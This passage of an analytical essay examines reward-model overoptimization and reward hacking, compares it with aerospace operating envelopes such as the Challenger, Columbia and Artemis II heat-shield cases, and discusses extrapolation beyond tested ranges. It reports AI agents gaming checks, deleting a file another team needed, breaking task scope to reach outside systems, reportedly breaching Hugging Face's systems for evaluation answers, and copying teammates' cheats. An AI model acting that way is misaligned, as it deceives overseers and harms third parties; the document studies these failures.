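Researchers have measured in some detail how strong optimization affects one kind of proxy, the reward model. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a model to score answers so that an answer scoring r₁ is preferred to one scoring r₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and 3 points means 95%. Developers then optimize a language model against these scores, either by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model step by step to make high-scoring answers more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that strong optimization moves the language model toward answers that were rare in the reward model's training data,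 where the scores are least reliable.

### A large model in place of human judges

Finding where the scores stop tracking quality would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its judgments. Each small model was a proxy for the goal, the gold score, which the researchers could compute for any answer.

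As they optimized harder against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that two formulas fitted the average gold score:

Best-of-n selection: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the gain from optimization and β sets the loss that eventually overtakes it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for selection and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

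Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score under selection then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates, and falls to 1.16 by 60,000 candidates. If β were 0.1, the peak would come at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion candidates.

β shrank smoothly as the reward models grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimization. For selection, α also changed smoothly with size, but for reinforcement learning one value of α fit every size. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal failure, because independent, normally distributed noise would not make the gold score fall.

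The size of the language model mattered less than expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### Predicting the turning point

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for selection using results from up to 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted the gold score well when they tried up to 60,000. In this setup, results under moderate pressure predicted results under much stronger pressure, which counts against Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

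But developers need gold scores to estimate α and β, and in practice they don't have them. They do have proxy scores, but Gao and colleagues never found a satisfactory formula for those. Developers could instead pay people to judge answers selected from small numbers of candidates and estimate α and β from those judgments. The estimates would have to be precise, though, because if α is 1, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.15 moves the peak from about 150 candidates to about 180,000.

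Extrapolating also requires the right formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and measures quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the same shape as the formula for selection, fitted about equally well. The two formulas can agree near the peak and differ beyond it. If both peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, then at d = 5 the quadratic gives a gold score of zero, while the reinforcement learning formula gives 0.77.

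The formulas also describe averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can be very different. Gao and colleagues give the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as an example.

| Candidates | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
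| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, though most people would probably rank them the other way. The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgment, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the two. They also warn against extrapolating their curves to AI systems that can deliberately manipulate a proxy, which theirs could not.

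### Sudden drops in more capable agents

Gao and colleagues found gradual declines, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that some declines are abrupt. They trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each somewhat different from the true reward, and made the agents more capable mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

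The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one case, an agent controlled a car joining a highway. The true reward depended mainly on journey times, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merged into the traffic and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which left its passengers stuck but let everyone else drive faster.

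With 20 cars, for example, merging might slow all of them to 28 metres per second. If one car stops and the other 19 travel at 30, the average is 28.5, so stopping one car scores higher on the proxy.

Testing the smaller networks would not have revealed this behavior, because they never stopped the car. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would have helped in the highway case, where it was negative. In the other cases the correlation was positive, even where optimization later reduced the true reward.

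In the four remaining cases, agents that did better on the proxy also did better on the true reward. In Riverraid, for example, one proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

The insulin result depends on a debatable choice of goal. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they define the true reward by the cost of treatment, though many patients would probably prefer the lower risk.

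The difference between the two studies may come partly from averaging. Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts, so sudden changes on single prompts, like those in the riddle, could blend into a smooth curve. Each of Pan and colleagues' agents had only one task, so a change of strategy showed up at once. Pan and colleagues also increased the agents' ability, while Gao and colleagues mostly increased the amount of search or training, and a smooth curve under one kind of pressure doesn't guarantee one under the other.

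### The gold-model experiment in 2026

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models and asked how much optimization a given amount of training data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then let each one choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached across the different numbers of answers.

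This peak rose roughly in line with √(log k), where k is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log k) by only 40%, and doubling its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in k explained 57.1% of the variation between peaks, log k explained 99.0%, and √(log k) explained 99.2%. The last two results are too close to favor either formula clearly, but √(log k) fitted significantly better than log k for the larger proxies.

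Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average gain in the gold score, assuming that gold scores are independent and normally distributed:

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pk)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit depends on k because k comparisons can cover at most 2k answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pk), more optimization can't raise the limit.

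To use this to set the amount of optimization without gold scores, developers would need to know p as well as the number of comparisons they collected, which they already know. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising at 13.3 nats if p is 1, and at 6.4 nats if p is 0.001. The limit also levels off rather than falling, so it doesn't explain why the gold score declines after its peak.

In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold scores. They optimized by selecting or reweighting existing answers, and did not train a language model against the proxies. Their results support a regular relation between data and the best achievable score, at least under selection. Developers would still have to check whether a particular proxy that works well with 10 candidates also works with 1,000.

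### How often current agents cheat

AI agents often have to pass an automatic check, such as a set of software tests. Passing the check without doing the task is called reward hacking, or cheating. The check is the proxy M, the task is the goal G, and a cheat is an output with a large positive discrepancy ξ.

Wang and colleagues divide reward hacking into four levels:

- Surface features: writing longer or more flattering answers because they tend to score well.
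- Reasoning: reaching the right final answer by a shortcut and making up the working.
- The evaluator: exploiting the biases of the model or person that assigns the score.
- The environment: changing the tests, logs or tools on which the score depends.

The survey argues that models move from the first level toward the last as they become more capable and are optimized harder. If so, checking weakly optimized models for padded answers would reveal little about whether strongly optimized ones will rewrite their tests. The order of the levels is part of a hypothesis that organizes many separate findings, not an experimental result.

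The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent has to free up space in a shared store of software files. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives some of the rates in the table.

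| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates show that proxies can fail on ordinary tasks, even when no one pushes them to an extreme. A proxy's reliability also depends on the optimizer. All the models faced the same scenarios, but passing a check was much better evidence of honest work from some models than from others.

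The rates do not show what happens under stronger pressure. The differences between models reflect different training, and Gray Swan's figures don't compare different levels of pressure on a single model. The averages can also hide a concentrated problem, since a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others.

Selection can also make rare bad outputs common, as it did in Gans's example. If 0.8% of runs cheat, independently of one another, and a cheating run always outscores the honest ones, then about 55% of the time the highest-scoring of 100 runs will be one that cheated.

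### Changing the task or the company

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports that all five models tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). An automated monitor found these cases and may have missed others, so the true rates could be higher.

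The newer GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of 11.4% and 12.6%, so cheating did not simply increase from one OpenAI model to the next. Sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points for each model, so these three can't be ranked reliably. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is.

In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a solution and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. *CS2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes a more systematic experiment, in which four models were given a simple sorting task in 24 versions. The versions varied the difficulty, the threats the models faced and whether the instructions prohibited cheating. When the task was impossible, the models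 often cheated, even where the instructions prohibited it.

An impossible task is an extreme case for a proxy because G can't rise, so only a larger ξ can raise the score. An agent that behaves honestly on solvable tasks may never have had to choose between accepting a low score and increasing ξ.

An agent's surroundings can affect whether it cheats as much as its task does. Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments on groups of AI agents, covering six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw the system accept a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

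The effect carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when they had no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Because Vaid controlled what the agents saw, these differences are good evidence that exposure causes cheating. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone therefore does not predict its rate in a team, even under the same optimization pressure.

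Two other benchmarks vary conditions that matter for stronger optimization. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) links tasks into chains of different lengths to imitate longer projects. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable opportunities to cheat into programming tasks and tests whether instructions also prevent cheats they don't mention. Both can show whether good behavior extends beyond the easiest conditions, but only up to the longest chain tested or for the cheats that someone thought to include.

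Cheating can also become more harmful without becoming more frequent. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models may find cheats that are harder to detect and do more damage. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a security evaluation. In a tally of cheating runs, this would count the same as a minor shortcut.

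Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that small cheats are a warning about settings where more is at stake. Some support comes from an Anthropic study from August 2026, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. But honesty on low-stakes tasks is much weaker evidence of honesty on high-stakes ones. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone, and Pan and colleagues' small networks always let the car merge.

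## Operating envelopes, safety margins and launches outside tested conditions

Nobody can test an aircraft in every combination of speed, altitude, weight and weather, so engineers approve it for a limited set of conditions, called its operating envelope, and make it stronger than those conditions require. If they want a larger envelope, they usually extend it a little at a time.

An envelope has to cover combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately. A plane may be safe in a sharp turn at low speed and in level flight at high speed, but break up in a sharp turn at high speed. Engineers therefore plot the permitted loads against airspeed and check the structure at every combination inside the boundary.

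### Limit load and ultimate load

The limit load on a part is the largest load engineers expect it to bear in service. The ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by a factor of safety. US federal rules for airliners set this factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies a different one (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). The current rules for smaller planes use the same figure (eCFR).

If a wing's limit load is 100 tonnes, its ultimate load is 150. At 100 tonnes the wing must not suffer harmful permanent bending. At 150 it may stay bent, but it has to hold for at least three seconds without breaking.

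A manufacturer can pull on a wing in a hangar until the load reaches 150 tonnes, although pilots should never load it beyond 100. Ordinary flights are therefore well inside the tested range for that kind of load. Concluding that the wing will hold on those flights still assumes that a wing strong enough for 150 tonnes is also strong enough for 100, which there are good physical reasons to believe.

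### What a margin covers

The extra 50 tonnes allows for scatter (the ordinary variation between wings and between flights) and for moderate errors in the calculations. Suppose a batch of weak metal has reduced a wing's strength from 150 tonnes to 130. The wing survives an unusual gust that puts 120 tonnes on it but breaks under one that puts 135 tonnes on it, so two moderate deviations together can use up the whole margin.

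The rules require larger safety margins where engineers know the uncertainty is large. The eCFR calls for special factors of safety for parts whose critical design values are uncertain, parts likely to deteriorate before their normal replacement, and parts that vary a lot because of how they are made or inspected.

Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* explains that each safety margin applies to a specific load condition, a single location on a part, and one mode of failure. A wing that can hold 150 tonnes once may still break after bearing 60 tonnes hundreds of thousands of times, because repeated loads make small cracks grow. Engineers know about metal fatigue, so they analyse it separately, but they can't do this for a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

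After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman gave an example of a false safety margin. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster rocket by a third of the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all. The erosion showed that they didn't understand what was happening, and nobody knew how deep it might go next time.

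### Widening an envelope in small steps

Flight testers often have to enter conditions that no aircraft of the same design has flown in before. One danger at high speed is flutter, a vibration in which the airflow feeds energy into the wings or tail. The vibration dies out below a certain speed, but above that speed it grows and can destroy an aircraft within seconds.

Testers can watch for flutter by measuring damping, which is how quickly a vibration dies out. They work in a cycle:

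1. Engineers predict the damping at a speed slightly above the fastest one tested so far.
2. The pilot flies at that speed and briefly shakes the aircraft, for example with a sharp tap on the controls.
3. Engineers compare the measured damping with the prediction.
4. If the two agree, the pilot goes slightly faster on the next test. If they don't, the testers stop and find out why.

The figures below are invented to show how this works.

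| Speed in knots | Predicted damping | Measured damping |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 320 | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 340 | 4.2% | 3.3% |

At 340 knots the aircraft is still flying normally, and a damping of 3.3% isn't dangerous in itself, but it is lower than the engineers predicted. They expected damping to fall by 0.4 points every 20 knots, which would bring it to zero at 550 knots. It fell by 1.2 points in the last step, and if it keeps falling at that rate, it will reach zero at about 395. The testers should therefore stop at 340.

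This method works only if something measurable changes before the failure and the steps are short enough for people to notice the change in time. Damping often falls gradually, which gives a warning, but the bent function in the earlier fertilizer example gives none before it turns down. Small steps can still limit the harm there, because the first step past the boundary doesn't go far beyond it, but they help much less if a single step is enough to destroy the aircraft.

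### Challenger and the cold morning

Rubber O-rings sealed the six joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a three-hour teleconference about the next morning's launch. The forecast was 31°F (about −1°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F.

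Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, in effect proposing an operating envelope that ended at the limit of their flight experience. They also had a physical reason for concern, because cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to fill a gap when a joint opens. NASA managers disputed the evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Challenger launched at an air temperature of 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

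The chart the engineers used showed only the seven flights with O-ring damage, which launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather, so a trend was hard to see. It is easier to see when the undamaged flights are included.

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

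If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. The sixteen undamaged flights had all taken place at 66°F or above, which was evidence that temperature mattered.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used all 23 flights to estimate the risk that NASA had taken. They fitted a logistic curve, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1:

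P(damage to an O-ring) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − bt))

Here t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The best fit has a at about 5.085 and b at about 0.1156, which gives these figures for the six main O-rings:

| Temperature | Chance of damage to each O-ring | Expected number damaged out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
| 36°F | 72% | 4.3 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

Damage to an O-ring didn't always cause disaster, because most joints had a working backup. Dalal and colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. They expressed their uncertainty about the 31°F figure as a distribution with a mean of at least 16%.

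The uncertainty at these temperatures was large even if the curve had the right shape. In a student project that used the same type of curve, Jackson found that the 95% intervals at 36°F ran from one damaged O-ring to all six.

### How much the estimate depended on the curve

No flight had taken place below 53°F, so the data don't directly show the shape of the curve there. Suppose the chance of damage follows the logistic curve down to 53°F and then stays at 26% at all lower temperatures. This second curve fits all 23 flights exactly as well. At 31°F it predicts 1.6 damaged O-rings, while the logistic curve predicts 4.9.

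The second curve also lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe at 31°F from 13% to about 4%, if a damaged O-ring is equally likely to lead to disaster at any temperature. That assumption is consistent with both the 13% and the 2% figures. A third curve could jump to 100% damage just below 53°F and fit the flights equally well.

But the launch decision depended much less on the choice of curve than the estimate did. Cold rubber seals less well, so it was reasonable to assume that damage would not become less likely as the temperature fell. Under that assumption, the flat curve is the most optimistic one available, and it still gives each O-ring a 26% chance of damage, four times the average over all earlier flights. A 4% chance of losing the crew would also have been a very good reason to wait for a warmer day.

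The engineers needed to know only the direction of the temperature effect, not what would happen at 31°F. Both the physics and the full flight record showed that direction. Thiokol's managers and NASA treated the lack of proof that the launch was unsafe as a reason to go ahead, although with no flights below 53°F, such proof was bound to be hard to find. The National Academies later published an appendix that used a trend and risk analysis of the O-rings as an example of suitable methods.

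### Columbia and a model built for small debris

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers had about two weeks to judge whether the damage would matter when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere.

To estimate the damage to the heat-resistant tiles under the wing, they used an equation called Crater. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), it predicts how deep a projectile will go into a tile. For a given tile, the depth is proportional to

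(L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3)

where L is the projectile's length, d its diameter, ρ its density and V its speed toward the tile, while V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. If everything else stays the same, including the ratio L/d, doubling the diameter doubles the depth.

Engineers had checked the equation with small pieces of debris. The board compared the conditions of those checks with the analysis for Columbia:

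| Quantity | Validated range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4–2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length ÷ diameter | 1–20 | 3.3 |
| Density, pounds per cubic foot | 1–3 | 2.4 |
| Speed, feet per second | up to 810 | about 700 |

The foam's density, speed and proportions were all within the validated range. But its volume was 400 times the largest tested, by the board's best estimate, and one of the sizes considered during the flight was 640 times the largest tested. The tests also used single tiles, whereas a shuttle's tiles sit together in groups.

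Crater predicted that the foam would go deeper than the full thickness of the tile, in which case hot gas could reach the aluminium underneath and burn through the wing. The engineers discounted this prediction. They regarded Crater as conservative because it had predicted more damage than occurred in tests with small debris. It also did not account for the tile's denser lower layer, which is much stronger than the outer one.

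The second reason had some physical basis, but the first assumed what the engineers needed to find out. Crater had erred on the safe side for projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, but nobody had checked whether it would do so for one of 1,200 cubic inches. The board concluded that the model's precision was unknown outside the validated limits. So its alarming output didn't prove that the wing had a hole, but the engineers had no good reason to feel reassured either.

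NASA staff made three requests for images of the wing in orbit, which could have provided better evidence, but managers declined to get them. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to such a large piece of foam.

Most of this analysis concerned the tiles, but the fatal damage was to the wing's front edge, which was made of reinforced carbon panels. For those panels the engineers used a similar equation, based on 1984 tests with pieces of ice less than an inch wide. It predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel, and in one of their scenarios the foam hit at 21 degrees. They judged that the foam would not break through at that angle because it is less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody analyzed it further, and the managers never got a full account of the assumptions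 behind it.

Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Investigators later made a hole in a panel from another shuttle, Atlantis, by firing a foam block at it. Warwick reports that the block's flat side hit the panel in this test, while only a corner had hit in the previous one. Investigators thought the hole was larger than the one in Columbia's wing, but within the range that could have caused the accident.

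### Success that did not widen the envelope

Columbia's managers were also confident because foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight. The original design rules didn't allow the fuel tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. As shuttles kept coming home with damaged tiles, NASA gradually came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. In an email quoted by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, one argument for continuing to fly was that no dangerous damage had occurred in 112 flights.

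Each flight added experience, as in stepwise testing, but flight testers choose the size of each step, predict what their instruments will show and stop if the prediction fails. Nobody chose the size of the foam or where it hit. On a flight three months before Columbia's last, a piece of about 240 cubic inches came off the same part of the tank and struck a booster. The piece that hit Columbia was about five times as large and struck a carbon panel on the wing. The booster's survival was very weak evidence that the panel would survive.

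The designers had expected almost no damage, so the damage was also a failed prediction. A flight tester who saw results that far from the prediction would have stopped. Before each accident, something unexpected had happened on earlier flights but the crews had come home safely, and people gave more weight to the safe returns than to the unexpected events.

### Flying Artemis II with the same heat shield

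NASA faced a similar choice after Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in late 2022. The Orion capsule came back with chunks missing from its heat shield. NASA's inspector general reported that the material had worn away differently than expected in more than 100 places, and listed the heat shield among several problems that posed "significant risks to the safety of the crew" (NASA OIG, 2024).

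The shield uses Avcoat, a material that chars as it heats up and gives off gas that carries heat away. The gas has to escape through the charred layer. Marín (2026), in *Artemisa II*, explains that for the Apollo capsules and an Orion test flight in 2014, workers injected Avcoat into a honeycomb cell by cell. For Artemis I, NASA switched to 186 separately moulded blocks, which were easier to make and inspect but let less gas through. The success of the 2014 flight was therefore weak evidence of how the new shield would perform, even though both used Avcoat.

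NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the blocks and cracked them. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that the more permeable parts of the Artemis I shield had not lost material in the same way, which supports this explanation. NASA also tested samples on the ground in jets of extremely hot gas, but it did not fly another uncrewed capsule to check its conclusion.

NASA kept the heat shield on Artemis II and changed the capsule's path instead. On Artemis I, Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and then descended again, which is called a skip entry. The new path avoided the full skip and was meant to cut the time at high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13, according to Marín. The choice was controversial, and *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire* mentions objections to keeping the same design.

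There were good reasons to object to the new plan. It put four people on board and depended on ground tests being more reliable than the earlier ones, which had not revealed the problem. The Space Review quotes a NASA official, Kshatriya, on "our inability to predict this in ground tests."

Artemis II landed safely on 10 April 2026. In its first inspections, NASA (2026) found that the heat shield had lost much less material than on Artemis I, in fewer and smaller pieces, and that this matched ground tests done after the earlier flight. By October, NASA had confirmed that the shield performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that NASA counted nine damaged spots, compared with 103 on Artemis I. According to *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74*, a NASA safety panel gave similar figures, and one member called the result "highly satisfying".

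The crew's safe return is weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if the chance of disaster had been one in twenty, they would have come home safely 95% of the time. The damage count is more informative, because NASA's explanation predicted less damage on the new path, and the damage fell by about 90%. The drop is also evidence against a rival explanation, that the blocks crack whenever they get hot enough.

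NASA's reasoning was better than in the two shuttle cases because the agency had identified a mechanism, reproduced the relevant conditions on the ground, and changed the flight path to weaken that mechanism. But the result covers only one shield on one path. EconoTimes reports that NASA has upgraded the shield for Artemis III to make its permeability more consistent. This is probably an improvement, but the switch from honeycomb to blocks was also an improvement in some respects, so engineers will need to check that the new material doesn't fail in some other way.

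### What carries over to optimized proxies

People who use proxies can copy several of these practices. They can write down an operating envelope that includes every condition the tests held constant. If developers have tested a reward model only by using it to choose the best of 10 answers from one language model, then choosing the best of 10,000, or the best of 10 from a different language model, is outside the envelope. As with Crater, a new use can be within range on most of the listed conditions and far outside it on the one that matters.

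They can also study the cases where nothing went wrong. Someone who studies only the runs in which an AI agent cheated may find both short and long tasks and see no pattern. Adding the honest runs might show that the agent cheated on nearly all the long tasks and very few of the short ones. And they can predict the goal's value before increasing the optimization pressure, then treat a wrong prediction as a reason to stop, even if the result is better than expected.

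The factor of 1.5 works for wings partly because engineers can measure both load and strength in tonnes and have long experience of how much each varies. It doesn't carry over to optimization pressure, which has no such agreed scale. Suppose developers have tested best-of-n selection with 1,000 candidates and want to test it at 1.5 times that pressure. They need 1,500 candidates if they measure pressure by the number of candidates, but about 19,000 if they measure it in nats of KL divergence. There is no evidence about how much error either margin would cover.

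The larger difference is that an optimizer tends to find a proxy's largest positive errors, whereas gusts don't become more likely because a wing is weak in a certain place. Suppose one combination of flight conditions in 100,000 would break a particular wing. If the conditions of each flight arise at random, the chance of meeting that combination over 1,000 flights is about 1%. But if a program chose the conditions to maximize some score, and the score happened to be highest at that combination, the wing could break on the first flight.

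Warning signs are also less reliable under optimization. The reading on a damping sensor falls as flutter approaches, whether or not anyone wants it to. But if developers include a warning sign in a proxy, the optimizer may improve the reading without removing the danger, as the imagined grid-managing agent did when it modified its own simulator. Developers can reduce this problem by measuring the goal in a way that doesn't affect the score, provided the optimizer can't interfere with the measurement.

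Aerospace engineering isn't entirely free of this problem, because people under pressure can search for a favourable answer, even though materials can't. In the months before Columbia's last flight, NASA was trying to launch a part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. The accident investigation board found that NASA praised workers for every spare day they found in the schedule, and that it skipped or deferred some tests it had previously considered requirements. Meeting the date was easier to measure than the risk of skipping a test, so schedule pressure weakened the checks that would have shown whether the shuttle was still within its envelope.

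## Can tests over a limited range certify a relation at extremes?

Engineers draw an operating envelope around the conditions they have tested, then widen it in small steps. A strong optimizer may take one enormous step instead. A skeptic can argue that no tests inside the envelope would justify that step:

1. People have tested the relation between proxy and goal only within a limited range, T.
2. Rival relations agree with it everywhere in T but differ from it outside.
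3. A strong optimizer will choose a state outside T.
4. The test results fit all these relations equally well, so they give no reason to prefer one of them.
5. Therefore, the tests alone do not certify the relation at the state the optimizer chooses.

The relation may still hold at that state. The skeptic claims only that the tests don't establish this without further assumptions. The impossibility theorem of Christiansen and colleagues supports premise 2 when the true relation could be any continuous function. To resist the conclusion, someone must rule out the rivals, keep the optimizer inside T, or explain why certification isn't needed.

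### Hume and tomorrow's bread

Skepticism about all predictions from past experience gives no special reason to worry about optimized proxies. In the eighteenth century, David Hume pointed out that bread has nourished people in the past, but that this doesn't prove it will nourish them tomorrow. Every past meal also fits a relation on which bread nourishes until midnight and poisons afterwards. If this argument rules out relying on a proxy at extremes, it seems to rule out eating bread tomorrow too. It would also rule out relying on this year's harvest to choose 120 kilograms of nitrogen again next year.

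The skeptic can accept that every prediction needs an assumption, but reply that some predictions need much stronger assumptions than others. If wheat yield can change by at most 0.05 tonnes per kilogram of nitrogen, tests at 100 and 120 kilograms predict the yield at any dose in between to within half a tonne. At 1,440 kilograms, the same limit allows an error of 66 tonnes, so an agronomist has to assume something much more specific about the curve to predict the yield there.

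Optimization makes the problem worse because an optimizer tends to pick states where the proxy overestimates their true value. When people apply their beliefs about bread to tomorrow's loaf, by contrast, nobody has picked that loaf for being an exception to those beliefs.

A relation can still hold far from the data it was tested on. Christiansen and colleagues note that some predictors do well on data that is far from the training data by any common measure. For example, the price of tea could rise a thousandfold without affecting how wheat responds to nitrogen. To decide whether to trust a relation after a change, people need to know enough about the subject to judge whether the change could affect it.

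### What simplicity can deliver

A scientist might reject premise 4 because a straight line is simpler than a line that bends just beyond the last test, and simpler relations deserve more credence. Bayes' theorem shows how this works. For two relations f and g,

P(f given data)/P(g given data) = P(f)/P(g) × P(data given f)/P(data given g)

If f and g make the same predictions throughout T, the last fraction is 1, so the tests don't change the odds between them. It may be reasonable to prefer f, but only for a reason we had before the tests. Premise 4 therefore still holds, and the question becomes how far we can trust the simplicity assumption.

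The assumption is very useful inside the tested range. A curve that wiggles between every pair of measurements needs many adjustable parameters, and most values of those parameters would fit the data badly. But a line that bends only beyond the range fits the data without any such adjustment.

Simplicity can still count against that bend. One common rule halves a relation's prior probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If describing a bend takes 10 more bits, each bent relation is 1/1,024 as probable as the straight line. But the bend could come in many places. If there are 512 possible places and no other rivals, the bent relations together are half as probable as the straight line, so the line has a probability of 67%. A more distant extreme leaves more places for a bend before it.

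Suppose, as a simple model, that a relation has the same unknown chance of continuing to hold each time its variable doubles, and that all values of this chance are equally likely before testing. If the relation has held through n doublings in tests, the probability that it holds through k more is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which falls as k grows.

| Doublings already tested | Survives the next one | Survives the next 10 | Survives the next 20 |
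|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 17% | 9% |
| 10 | 92% | 52% | 35% |
| 44 | 98% | 82% | 69% |

A relation that holds for a spring from 5 to 10 centimetres has held over one doubling. Newton's law of gravitation has held over about 44 doublings of distance, from the roughly 20 centimetres between the lead balls in Henry Cavendish's laboratory to the 4.5 billion kilometres between the Sun and Neptune. So a wide tested range justifies more confidence beyond it, though less and less further from that range.

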